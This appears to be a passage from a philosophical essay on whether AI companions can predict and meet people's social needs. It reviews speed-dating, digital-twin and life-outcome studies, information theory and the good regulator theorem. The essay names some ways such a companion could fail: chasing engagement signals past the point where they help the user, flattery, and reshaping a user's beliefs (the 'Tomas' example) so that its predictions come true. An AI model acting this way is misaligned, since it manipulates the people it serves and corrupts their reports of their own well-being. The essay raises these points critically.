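The result held in a tougher test, in which the researchers trained their models on the 2005 students and applied them to the 2007 students. The models' predictions correlated at .19 with how choosy students were and at .26 with how popular they were. For relationship effects, the correlations were close to zero, at −.06 for men and .02 for women. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Romantic Matches Are Hard to Predict Before People Meet*, Joel attributes this to a "shared experience that happens when you meet someone that can't be predicted beforehand".

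The study also reviews some evidence for hidden needs. Earlier research found that people's stated preferences hardly help to predict whom they will like in person. If Laura says she prefers extraverted men and Ben says he is extraverted, she is no more likely to be attracted to him. A companion app that asks users to choose a personality from a menu relies on the same sort of self-knowledge.

Joel and colleagues worried that their method might be unable to detect relationship effects, so they tried again using what the students had written just after each date. This time the models explained 16% to 29% of the variation, and the best predictor was a feeling of chemistry. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the same student reported both the chemistry and the desire on the same two-minute form. It shows that relationship effects in these data were real and that random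 forests could find them, but not that an onlooker could have.

Joel and colleagues discuss three possible reasons why the questionnaires completed before the dates failed to predict compatibility. The questionnaires may have left out whatever matters. Compatibility may be the sum of many tiny interactions between two people's traits, which only a sample of many thousands could reveal, as in the search for genes that influence height or education. Or attraction may arise in the meeting itself, so that nothing measured earlier could predict it. Only the last of these would limit a superintelligence, because a company with tens of millions of users could ask better questions and collect a large enough sample.

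The students were also too similar for the study to detect large, obvious kinds of compatibility, such as people's preference for partners of their own age or religion. Nearly all of them were about 19 or 20, and they attended the same university. In the general population, those preferences would make some relationship effects easy to predict. The study also measured desire after only four minutes, which is very different from what anyone needs in a friend of twenty years.

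### Couples who already know each other

*Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) is a much larger study of established couples. It pooled 43 datasets from 29 laboratories, covering 11,196 couples followed for 14 months on average. Both partners had answered questions about themselves, such as how anxious or agreeable they were, and about the relationship, such as how often they fought.

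A person's own view of the relationship explained about 45% of the variation in how satisfied they were at the start, while both partners' individual characteristics together explained 21%. Adding these characteristics to the person's own view of the relationship didn't improve the prediction, and neither did adding the partner's view. The most reliable predictor was how committed people *thought* their partner was, which fits Baumeister and Leary's emphasis on believing that someone cares.

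The 45% should be discounted somewhat, because it partly measures how consistently people describe the same feeling. A person who feels lucky to have their partner will probably also say that the relationship is satisfying, and these may be two ways of expressing one attitude. The researchers removed trust, intimacy, love and passion from the predictors for this reason, but it seems they could have removed more. In *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) found that a single general factor captures most of the variance across 34 common relationship measures.

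The finding that most supports the objection is that nothing measured at the start of the study explained more than 5% of the differences in how people's satisfaction with their relationship later changed. Even if two people filled in long questionnaires about themselves and their marriage, you would still have very little idea whether their satisfaction would rise or fall.

You would expect change to be hard to predict if the course of a relationship depends on what happens during it. But a change score also includes the noise in each measurement used to calculate it, so some of the unpredictable part may not have been real change. The models also received only the answers from the start of each study, so they couldn't use a quarrel in the fourth month to predict someone's mood in the fifth. A friend, or an AI that talks to someone every evening, would have that information.

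### What makes error irreducible

To say whether a failed prediction reflects the world or the method, you need to split the error in two. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, do this for forecasts of how people's lives turn out. Call the known facts about a person X, the outcome Y, and the prediction f(X). Then:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

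The left-hand side is the average squared error of the predictions. The first term on the right is the *irreducible error*, which is how much the outcome varies among people whose known facts are identical. The last term is the *learning error*, the gap between the prediction and the true average for such people. A better algorithm or more training examples can shrink the learning error but not the irreducible error, because no method can distinguish between people whose known facts are identical.

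Suppose that 100 people give identical answers to a questionnaire, but after bad news, 60 of them want to be left alone and 40 want company. A predictor that has only their answers must treat them all alike, so even a superintelligence could do no better than guess "alone" every time and be wrong about 40 of them.

Suppose we also ask the 100 people whether they phoned anyone the last time they had bad news. Fifty say no, and 45 of those want to be alone. Fifty say yes, and 35 of those want company. The best predictor now makes 5 mistakes in the first group and 15 in the second, half as many as before, and the improvement comes entirely from the added information. Error is irreducible only relative to the information available. So when someone says that a person's needs are inherently unpredictable, we should ask what information they assume the predictor has.

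Lundberg and colleagues' own case comes from a study that followed thousands of children born around 2000 in 20 large US cities, interviewing parents, teachers and the children themselves. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The best predictions of school grades at 15 explained 19% of the variation, though the team that made them had 12,942 facts about each child up to the age of nine.

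To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done far better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. Some outcomes depended on events that happened after the last data collection. Bella had been a happy child, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella started to fail at school. Charles's grades collapsed during a term when he attended online school from the basement and played video games, then recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

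In other cases the information existed but the survey had missed it. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother's life was in disorder. Another girl, Hennessey, chose "not very close", the survey's lowest option, to describe her relationship with her mother. That put her in the same category as children whose mothers were only a bit distant, although hers sometimes threw her out of the house.

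The difference between Bella and Hennessey matters to the dispute about AI friends. Nobody could have put the death of Bella's father into a dataset when she was nine. But Hennessey knew what her home was like, and she described it when somebody asked her properly. Much of what "appears in no data" is like Hennessey's account, missing because nobody asked or because the form had no box for it.

But more information doesn't always bring better predictions. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts there are 2 to the power of 12,942 possible kinds of child, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so almost nobody in the training data resembles the child whose grades you want to predict. Extra facts lower the irreducible error but can raise the learning error, unless the predictor has many more cases or already knows a lot about how people work. Lundberg and colleagues doubt that experts have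 that kind of knowledge about how lives unfold. A superintelligence might have it, which is one way greater intelligence would plausibly help.

They expect forecasts of this sort to be inaccurate as a rule, except probably when an outcome closely resembles its own past values or the forecast covers a very short period, such as a day. Bella's grades at 15 were hard to foresee when she was nine, but it is easy to guess on Thursday that a girl whose father died on Wednesday will not want to do her homework. Most of what a friend has to predict is closer to the guess about homework.

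The speed-dating result therefore can't settle much, because the models' total error was as large as it could be, but the study can't show how much of it was irreducible. Some newer work tries to lower the learning part of the error. *Love First, Know Later* (2025) presents a system in which two language models act out the speed date. Each one plays a dater from a written description, producing private thoughts as well as spoken replies. Another model, in the role of a relationship psychologist, reads the spoken part and scores the couple's compatibility from 0 to 10. This is an ingenious way to apply general knowledge about people, but the acted date contains no facts about Laura and Ben beyond those in their descriptions. If the way Ben laughs will draw them together and his description doesn't mention it, the models can't discover it.

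### Simulating one person's answers

Since 2024, researchers have tried to predict individuals more directly by giving a language model a great deal of information about a real person and telling it to answer new questions as that person would. The result is often called a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, ran the best-known study of this kind. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, asking for the story of their life and following up on what they said. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. Then the researchers simulated each person and compared the simulation's answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-established survey of American attitudes. They first reported in 2024 that simulations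 built from the interviews matched people about 85% as well as people matched themselves two weeks later. They have since rerun the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

| Source of the answers | Share that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Simulation with the interview | 69.4% |
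| Simulation with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with the interview and surveys | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

A strong language model that knew someone's age, sex, race and politics predicted their answers barely better than a rule that always guesses the most popular answer. This supports the claim that people differ in ways their demographics don't reveal. But giving the model the person's interview and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation's accuracy and the person's own consistency in answering. So a model can learn much about how a person differs from others from a couple of hours of their own words.

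The last row can mislead readers in a way that is unfair to the objection. It looks like the highest accuracy a twin could reach, and researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by it. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1.0 on this scale means the simulation matches a person as well as the person did two weeks later. But a perfect predictor could score above 1.0. A woman who is undecided about a question might say yes on 80% of days. Asked on two different days, she would agree with herself 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but someone who always predicted yes would be right 80% of the time. So a twin that reached 79.5% would not necessarily have learned everything it could about a person.

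When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. For questions like these, the gains from knowing someone better seem to run out early, which counts against the idea that an AI with 3,600 hours of conversation would understand you far better than a friend with 1,000. Perhaps the extra hours would help more with questions about intimate matters. The survey asks about things like religion, politics and confidence in institutions, and a person's position on those usually comes across quickly.

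The simulations did worse at predicting how people would behave in games with money at stake, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Simulations given a person's two-hour interview and survey answers came no closer to that person's real choices than simulations given only demographic facts, and none did better than predicting the average for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves without capturing how that understanding turns into behaviour. If so, this is the best evidence in these studies for hidden needs, because a friend has to deal with what you do as well as what you say about yourself.

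Other researchers have been less successful. Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University built a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. Twins made from it predicted answers to further questions with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers. A team including Peng, Gui and Toubia then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). These measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748. Simulations given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

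The average correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic version. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins captured about 4% of the differences between people. Changing the underlying model made little difference. The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 specially trained on the dataset, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23.

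A method can score well on accuracy but poorly on correlation, because knowing what people are generally like is enough to raise accuracy a lot. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people from similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control. In Kenny's terms, a system can do well by learning the group mean while learning almost nothing about the deviations from it, and the objection is entirely about those deviations.

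Several studies in 2026 found that language models struggle to predict how individuals differ. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies using digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. The twins reproduced the average effects but carried little information about which individuals differed from the average. Wang, Hunt and colleagues point out that shuffling simulated answers at random among the people they were supposed to represent would leave the averages unchanged. Newer models and richer information improved some results but did not reliably fix this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could estimate people's personality scores from their writing, and found that many of them stayed close to what they would have guessed about anyone. GPT-4 did best,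 for some traits.

Park and colleagues partly answer this. Their demographic simulations behaved as the critics describe, agreeing with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations that used interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The two studies probably disagree because their twins had to predict different things. Park and colleagues asked about attitudes, and the twins had already seen answers to neighbouring questions from the same survey. Peng and colleagues used unfamiliar situations. A friend has to make both kinds of prediction. Your views on religion in March are a good guide to your views in April, but when you are made redundant for the first time, nobody, including you, has seen how you react to it before.

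The kind of information also matters. According to *Large language models predict cognition and education*, language models that read essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. In free writing, people unintentionally reveal things that a questionnaire's designer doesn't think to ask about. This gives some support to the hope that an AI could learn things about its users that they couldn't tell it.

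These studies test the twins on a fairly narrow task. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls Park and colleagues' result the strongest evidence available that an AI can reproduce a particular person, but notes that it covers only recorded answers, with no test over time or by people who know the person intimately. None of the studies asked a twin the kind of question this section is concerned with, such as what to say to Halina after her brother drowned.

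### What is left of the objection

The evidence supports the claim that people differ in what they need. Relationship effects were the largest part of attraction on the speed dates, and demographic facts were of almost no use in Park and colleagues' simulations. But this alone is a weak objection, and it even gives a customisable AI an advantage. If everyone had the same ideal friend, Dev would suit everybody and there would be nothing to gain from fitting a companion to its user. Someone like Ana benefits when a friend can be more like Finn.

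The claim about hidden needs is partly right. People are poor judges of what will attract them, and their accounts of themselves didn't help to predict what they did in the games. But a need that a person doesn't know about can still show up in data. A need, as this debate uses the word, does lasting damage when it goes unmet, so it ought to leave traces. Someone who needs company and doesn't get it might sleep badly, stop answering messages, or tell the same story three times in a week. A need that never affected anything a person did or felt would also be hard for a human friend to meet, except by luck, and it is doubtful that it would count as a need. The objector can fairly reply that such traces may come late and be hard to read. You may see that a man is miserable long before you can tell which of several things he is missing.

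The claim that needs form and change within a relationship holds up best. It fits Bella's unhappy adolescence and the failure to predict either relationship effects before people met or which couples would grow happier. Thin data and small samples could also have produced these results, so they don't prove the claim. The evidence is thinnest for the period after two people meet, while they are still becoming important to each other. *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2021) describes this period as a gap in the research. The study followed 208 single people for seven months and collected 7,179 reports on 1,065 potential partners. We would need a similar study of people with new AI companions to find out how quickly their needs change and whether the AI keeps up.

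Still, the claim is plausible even without such a study, and it would remain true however capable AI became, because nobody can have data on an event that hasn't happened yet. A superintelligence might estimate how likely two people are to end up with a Sunday phone call, but it couldn't know that they will.

This rules out designing a friend to fit someone perfectly before the first conversation, but it is a much weaker objection to a friend who learns along the way. Your human friends couldn't have predicted your needs before they met you any better than the random forests did. If an AI can learn from talking to you, as Halina's did about her drafts, it can find out what it didn't know at the start in time for most purposes. The objection would be decisive only if being a good friend required knowing the person beforehand.

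The objection keeps some force in situations that come up once. Halina's companion could learn how she takes criticism from hundreds of drafts, but it had no earlier bereavement to show it how she grieves. Neither her past behaviour nor other people's would have settled whether she wanted a message that night or silence. Her cousin offered the sofa, perhaps without knowing either.

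## Whether an AI friend must predict a person or can learn as it goes

Defenders of AI friendship can argue that an AI companion doesn't have to know in advance what you need, because it can try something, see how you respond and adjust. A thermostat similarly keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. It measures the temperature, switches the heating on if the room is too cold, and measures again, so it handles an unexpected frost as well as any other.

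A companion that keeps paying attention can respond even to a need nobody could have foreseen. This is a good reply to much of the objection that people's needs are too particular to predict.

But someone has set a thermostat's target temperature, and its thermometer measures the room's temperature directly. The heating takes effect within the hour, and a room that gets too warm for a while comes to no harm. An AI companion may have none of these advantages.

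### When to try something new

Any system that learns by trying things has to divide its time between doing what has worked so far (exploitation) and trying what might work better (exploration). A diner who always orders her favourite dish never finds out whether she would prefer another, but if she orders something new every night, she will eat many dinners she doesn't like.

Suppose teasing cheers Halina up on 70% of bad evenings. Her AI has never tried asking about her childhood. It thinks there is a 25% chance that this would work 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that it would work only 40% of the time. If the AI had just one evening with her, it should tease her, because asking about her childhood would have only a 52.5% chance of working (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4).

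If the AI expects to see Halina through 1,000 more bad evenings, it should try the questions. Twenty evenings are enough to tell a 90% success rate from a 40% one almost every time. If the questions turn out worse, Halina loses about six good evenings (20 × 0.3) and the AI goes back to teasing. If they turn out better, she gains about 200 good evenings (1,000 × 0.2). Weighted by probability, these two outcomes give an expected gain of about 45 good evenings.

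So the longer a friendship will last, the more useful early experiments are. They don't help with an event that happens only once, such as the death of Halina's brother, because the AI would have no later chance to use what it learned. The calculation also leaves out how she would feel if she noticed that the AI was testing her. Human friends try things out on each other too, but they rarely plan to do it over twenty evenings.

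### How many answers it takes to know someone

A companion's task gets harder as more facts about a person matter. Suppose there are 30, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether she wants advice when she is upset, or whether she prefers company to quiet when she is ill. These facts allow 2³⁰, or about a billion, different kinds of people. Each correct answer halves the possibilities, so 30 correct answers are enough to identify which kind she is. Sixty facts would allow about a billion billion kinds of people but take only 60 answers.

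People's answers are not always correct, though. Suppose each one is wrong 20% of the time, because the person was tired or polite, or because the AI misunderstood. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a message can tell you, measures information in bits. One bit is what you learn from a perfectly reliable answer to a question that was equally likely to go either way. If an answer is wrong with probability p, it carries

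1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. For p = 0.2 this comes to about 0.28. Settling thirty facts takes 30 bits, so the AI needs at least 30 ÷ 0.278, or about 108, answers.

A real companion would need more answers than this minimum. If it kept rephrasing its question about each fact until one answer led the other by five, it would need about 250 answers on average and would get all thirty facts right about 97% of the time. At one useful answer an evening, that would take eight months, compared with three and a half for the minimum.

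People also change. Suppose each fact has a 5% chance of flipping in any month. This creates about 0.286 bits of new uncertainty per fact, or 8.6 bits across all 30 facts, so the AI needs at least 31 answers a month to keep up. One answer an evening would be barely enough. An AI that stopped learning would typically be wrong about one or two facts after a month and about eleven after a year.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

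- Each fact is equally likely to be yes or no, and knowing one tells you nothing about the others. Real people are easier than this. If nine people in ten gave the same answer to each question, thirty facts would amount to only about 14 bits, and as few as 51 answers could settle them.
- The AI gets a single yes or no at a time. In practice, a rambling story about someone's mother might settle five facts at once.
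- Errors are independent, so asking again helps. But a man who sincerely believes that he wants an easygoing friend will give the same wrong answer a hundred times. If people were mistaken about a fifth of the facts in this way, the AI would stay wrong about six of the thirty however often it asked. It would have to watch what they did instead.
- The thirty facts are the ones that matter.
- The AI finds out quickly whether it was right.

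If the last three conditions held, learning as it goes would be easy for a superintelligence and manageable for a much weaker system. Even with a billion possible profiles, a companion could narrow them down by asking questions over time.

### Whether a good regulator must be a model

One might object that a companion can't respond well without an internal model of the person, so learning as it goes is just a form of prediction. A theorem in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seems to support this. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anyone who wants to control a complicated system well must model it.

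In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system can be in various states, a regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators follows a fixed rule, always taking the same action in the same state.

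A regulator that sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B when the system is in the same state isn't the best possible one, because outcomes would vary less if it always produced whichever of the two was more common overall. A best regulator might choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome, but this has no benefit, and removing the randomness leaves a fixed rule.

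Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system, but only in a very weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the rule could assign the same action to every state. In his 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth says Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He also notes that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which no friend can do. Low entropy also isn't the same as well-being, since a companion that left Halina equally miserable every evening would get a perfect score.

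Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every successful regulator, including those that see only part of their surroundings. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently, but the beliefs may be trivial. For example, you could describe a doorstop as believing that the door is in one of the positions where it should be. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. A close friend is more like the detective, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

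Other results come closer to explaining when a companion needs a real model. Wentworth considers a regulator that gets its information in stages, can store only a limited amount, and doesn't know which of many decisions it will have to make later. To do as well as possible, it must keep the equivalent of a probability for every state the system might be in. A friend is often in this position. Something Halina mentions about her brother in March may matter in October for a reason nobody could have guessed. An AI that stores every word can avoid summarising, but it still has to work out in October what her words imply.

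Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned the probabilities that govern its environment, because one could work them out from its choices. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of a certain result. If the agent achieves goals of up to 51 steps as often as any agent could, one could estimate that chance from its choices to within ten percentage points. If it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate would still be within about fourteen points. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned these probabilities.

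This proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible, and rules that never change, which is a poor description of a person. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The general idea seems right for friendship too. An AI that only has to cheer Tomas up tonight might get by without a model of him. But to help him become less afraid of other people over the next five years, it needs some idea of what each step will lead to.

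But the AI could build this model during the friendship, so these theorems don't support the objection that it would have to know Tomas beforehand. Richens and colleagues expect that an agent that can't model its environment in advance will have to learn some of it while acting, no faster than it can interact with that environment. A superintelligence may need fewer evenings with Tomas than a human friend would, but it can't speed up the evenings it does need.

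### Late effects and lasting mistakes

Conant and Ashby called correcting errors after the fact, as a thermostat does, "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". The regulator can respond only after something has gone wrong, so some variation always remains. Their example is a cow. When its blood gets too cold, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But in an icy wind, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its body starts producing heat before its blood cools.

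A companion that only corrects its mistakes would likewise have to let Halina get hurt before it could comfort her properly. This matters little when the mistake is a badly timed joke, because the AI can notice that she has gone quiet and apologise. When mistakes are serious, the AI would do better to predict the cause, as the cow does.

Some effects also appear too late to learn from. Suppose a style of friendship is pleasant every evening but leaves a person less able to cope alone, and the difference takes five years to show. Over forty years the companion could try only eight styles, and the person would be ageing throughout. Data from other users would help, because an AI with millions of friends can compare many styles at once. But it can learn from other users only about effects that people share. That would help little with the needs particular to one person, which the AI was supposed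 to learn from that person.

The psychologist Paul Bloom worries about a slow effect like this. *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (Bloom, 2025) argues that the discomfort of loneliness shapes people in ways they don't recognise, and that we may not like what we become without it. If he is right, a companion that kept someone's loneliness close to zero would get good results every night for years, and its measurements might never show what the person had missed learning from being lonely.

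Finally, some mistakes can't be undone. An AI might encourage Tomas to leave his job or cut off his father, or reassure him about a chest pain that turns out to be a heart attack. The sum about Halina's teasing depended on the AI being able to go back to what it did before a failed experiment, and here it can't. Most disasters can be avoided without special insight, though. An AI doesn't have to know Tomas well to know that chest pain calls for a doctor. It can also choose actions that leave it room to change course. After the drowning, it could have sent Halina one sentence and then waited, instead of writing her a long letter. But silence sometimes hurts people too, and a companion that always chose the cautious option would be a dull friend.

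### When the signal is not the need

A thermostat above the fireplace will keep that wall at 20 degrees while the rest of the house freezes. An AI companion has a similar problem, because it can't measure a person's well-being directly. It can only measure things that usually go along with well-being, such as how long the person talks, whether they come back the next day and what they say when asked.

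Suppose an AI friend tracks how long Tomas talks to it each evening. The first hour does him good, but every further hour cuts into his sleep or keeps him from seeing anyone else. At first he talks for ten minutes. As the AI becomes better company, he talks for longer and feels better, so all its evidence suggests that longer is better. Once he talks for more than an hour, the extra time harms him, but the number the AI tracks keeps going up. A clumsy companion might never keep him talking that long, so greater skill makes the problem worse.

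Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who chatted with an AI character for hours without a break, felt he was starting to become addicted, and realised that he enjoyed its company more than that of 99% of people. A system that measured only time and enjoyment would have counted this as a success. Approval is not a safe measure either, as OpenAI found with its flattering update. Some trials of AI companions, discussed later, found that users became attached without benefiting.

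People often don't know what would make them happier, so an AI friend can't always find out by asking them. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert study affective forecasting, or how people predict their own feelings. In one study with colleagues, they asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after being refused tenure, a permanent post. The academics expected to be much less happy than people who had been refused turned out to be. Students likewise expected a breakup to hurt more after two months than it did for those who had been through one. Wilson and Gilbert think people overlook how good they are at making sense of misfortune and getting over it.

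A companion can partly avoid relying on people's forecasts by asking how they feel now. "How was Sunday?" is a better question than "Would you be happier if we talked every Sunday?" because answering it doesn't require a prediction. But these questions can miss slow effects, since Tomas can accurately report that he enjoyed Sunday without knowing how a thousand such Sundays are affecting him.

Asking people what they prefer can also create the preference. In experiments that began around 1970, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people said they would rather play the safer bet but asked for more money to give up the riskier one. These answers conflict, so they can't both have revealed a settled preference. People seem to have formed a preference while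 answering, and the form of the question seems to have affected which features of the bets they paid attention to.

If some social needs are like this, Halina might say yes to both "Shall I check on you more often?" and "Would you like more time to yourself?" These answers would carry far less information about her than the 0.28 bits in the earlier calculation, because they depend on how the questions are worded. Other preferences are more stable. Halina knows that she wants to hear about flaws first, and rewording the question probably wouldn't change her answer.

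More worryingly, a companion could reduce its errors by changing the person. If an AI tells Tomas often enough that he is a solitary type who doesn't need many people, he may come to believe it, see fewer people, and be content with what the AI can give him. Its predictions would then be very accurate, and he would say he was satisfied. A superintelligence with superhuman social skills could probably do this. To rule it out, you would need a measure of how Tomas is doing that the AI can't influence, and it is hard to think of one that the AI could also learn from.

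A thermostat also can't detect that a house is damp, because it measures only temperature. Suppose the companion's list of thirty facts covers only what Halina likes to receive, but she misses having somebody who depends on her. None of the thirty answers would reveal this. The AI might notice that she stays low on evenings when its model predicts she should be fine, and conclude that its list is incomplete, but it wouldn't know what was missing.

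Greater intelligence should help a great deal here. An AI that has read most of what people have written about being unhappy can think of many things a person might need, and it could ask her open questions instead of yes-or-no ones. A human friend would think of fewer, but she knows many of them from having needed them herself.

### People who refuse to be predicted

The limits discussed so far all come from information that is late, misleading or missing. Some writers have thought that people would be unpredictable even to someone with complete information.

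The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), a bitter former civil servant, mocks the thinkers of his day who expected science to tabulate human desires like logarithms and so make everyone happy. He thinks a man given every comfort would still do something stupid or nasty, purely to prove to himself that he was a man and not a piano key. If you told the man that you could calculate this too, he would go mad on purpose to get his own way.

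A century later, Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, turned this attitude into something like a proof. He imagined a predictor and a chooser who meet these conditions:

- The chooser wants to prove any prediction wrong, and cares about this more than about which option she ends up with.
- She knows all the information that the predictor has about her.
- She has the time and ability to work out what follows from it.

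Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will order tea. She works this out and orders coffee. The prediction was false, so the information must have contained a mistake. So if all the information is true, it can't imply any particular prediction. Keeping the prediction secret makes no difference, because she works it out herself.

Scriven argues that she could defy the prediction even if the predictor knew everything about her, and he supports this with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. If Scriven defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched is less than one in a thousand.

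Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. But the predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including all her calculating, and the chooser has to work out what the predictor will conclude. Suppose the predictor needs at least one hour more than the chooser spends, while the chooser needs at least as many hours as the predictor spends. Then they can't both finish. If he spends eleven hours and she spends ten, he finishes and predicts correctly, but she doesn't finish. If both spend eleven, she finishes and he has to guess.

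On this account, Scriven showed that for any given predictor there can be a chooser who escapes him, but not that any single chooser can escape every predictor. Lewis and Richardson also consider a chooser who puts off her decision until she has finished calculating, however long that takes. Unless the hidden premise is true, she might have to calculate forever against an equally patient predictor, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle. This objection to the strong conclusion seems decisive to me, especially when the predictor is a superintelligence, which would easily out-calculate Tomas.

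Tomas could still choose by tossing a coin. Scriven notes that someone who chooses at random among n options reduces any predictor's chance of success to one in n. But this is an odd way to treat a friend, and Tomas would give up whatever he would have gained by choosing for himself.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets aside the arguments that predicting a person would take unlimited computing power and that the person could defy the prediction. The predictor needs only a bit more computing power than the person has, and can put the prediction in a sealed envelope that the person opens after choosing. Aaronson asks instead whether the laws of physics would let anyone gather enough information about a brain to predict it without destroying it. Quantum mechanics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so if tiny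 quantum events in the brain affect what people do, some of their choices might be impossible to predict even with the most advanced technology.

Aaronson asks whether people are sometimes unpredictable in a way that doesn't allow even reliable odds. He calls this kind of unpredictability Knightian, a term from economics. It is stronger than ordinary chance. A forecaster can't tell you for certain whether there will be a storm in Shanghai on a given day next year, but she might reliably put the odds at 23%. Aaronson regards his question as scientifically open, and remains sceptical of the picture he builds around it.

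Even if a machine could not predict a person's major decisions, that would probably make little difference to friendship. Aaronson grants that people are often very predictable. He imagines a machine that correctly predicts most of people's choices of dinner, films and socks but regularly fails to predict their most important decisions. Most human friends predict less well than that machine. When someone they have known for years suddenly leaves a marriage or joins a monastery, they are astonished but still help with the move. An AI friend that can learn as it goes could do the same.

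### Wanting to be understood

Scriven's argument assumes a chooser who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, but somebody who wants a friend to understand her usually wants its guesses to be right. She volunteers information and corrects misunderstandings, and if the AI guesses that she would like to talk about her brother, she doesn't refuse just to prove it wrong. She also can't work out all the information behind the AI's guesses, because she has forgotten most of the 3,600 hours of conversation they are based on. Two of Scriven's three conditions therefore fail for her, so his argument doesn't apply.

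A companion that doesn't announce its predictions would still reveal some of them through its behaviour. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who turns down a reckless driver without giving a reason. The driver understands what the agent expects, and may drive more carefully to prove him wrong. Similarly, if the companion always changes the subject just before Halina gets upset, she will eventually notice.

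Some people would love an AI friend that could predict them, and others would feel reduced to a machine. Many would feel both, such as a fifteen-year-old who complains that nobody understands him and is furious when his mother finishes his sentence. Being hard to sum up can matter to a person as much as company does. In self-determination theory, it falls under autonomy rather than relatedness.

A companion that learns as it goes could discover that someone dislikes being predicted, and hold back. It could let him finish his own sentences, offer two suggestions when it was sure which he would choose, and ask questions it already knew the answers to, but this would work only until he found out. Aaronson thinks that if someone could reliably produce correct predictions of your choices from sealed envelopes, your idea of yourself would probably change as radically as if you had known the predictions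 in advance. A user who found that his companion had described a quarrel in detail a week before it happened might not want to talk to it again. Human friends also sometimes ask things they already know, and people tend to forgive it if they believe the friend did it for their sake.

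## The objection that a friend must be someone who cares

Suppose Halina's AI companion chose its words perfectly after her brother drowned. It waited until she had slept, then sent one sentence about a joke he always made at airports, and she cried and felt better. Some philosophers would still say that no friend had comforted her, because nobody on the other side of the screen was sorry. They can deny that an AI meets the need for a friend however well it predicts and responds to people.

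Several objections of this kind are often made together, although they have different grounds. Some are about whether the AI has feelings. Others are about what a person can do for an AI, whom the person is missing, or how much power one has over the other. If an AI really did have feelings, that would answer some of these objections and strengthen others.

### Whether the companion has to care

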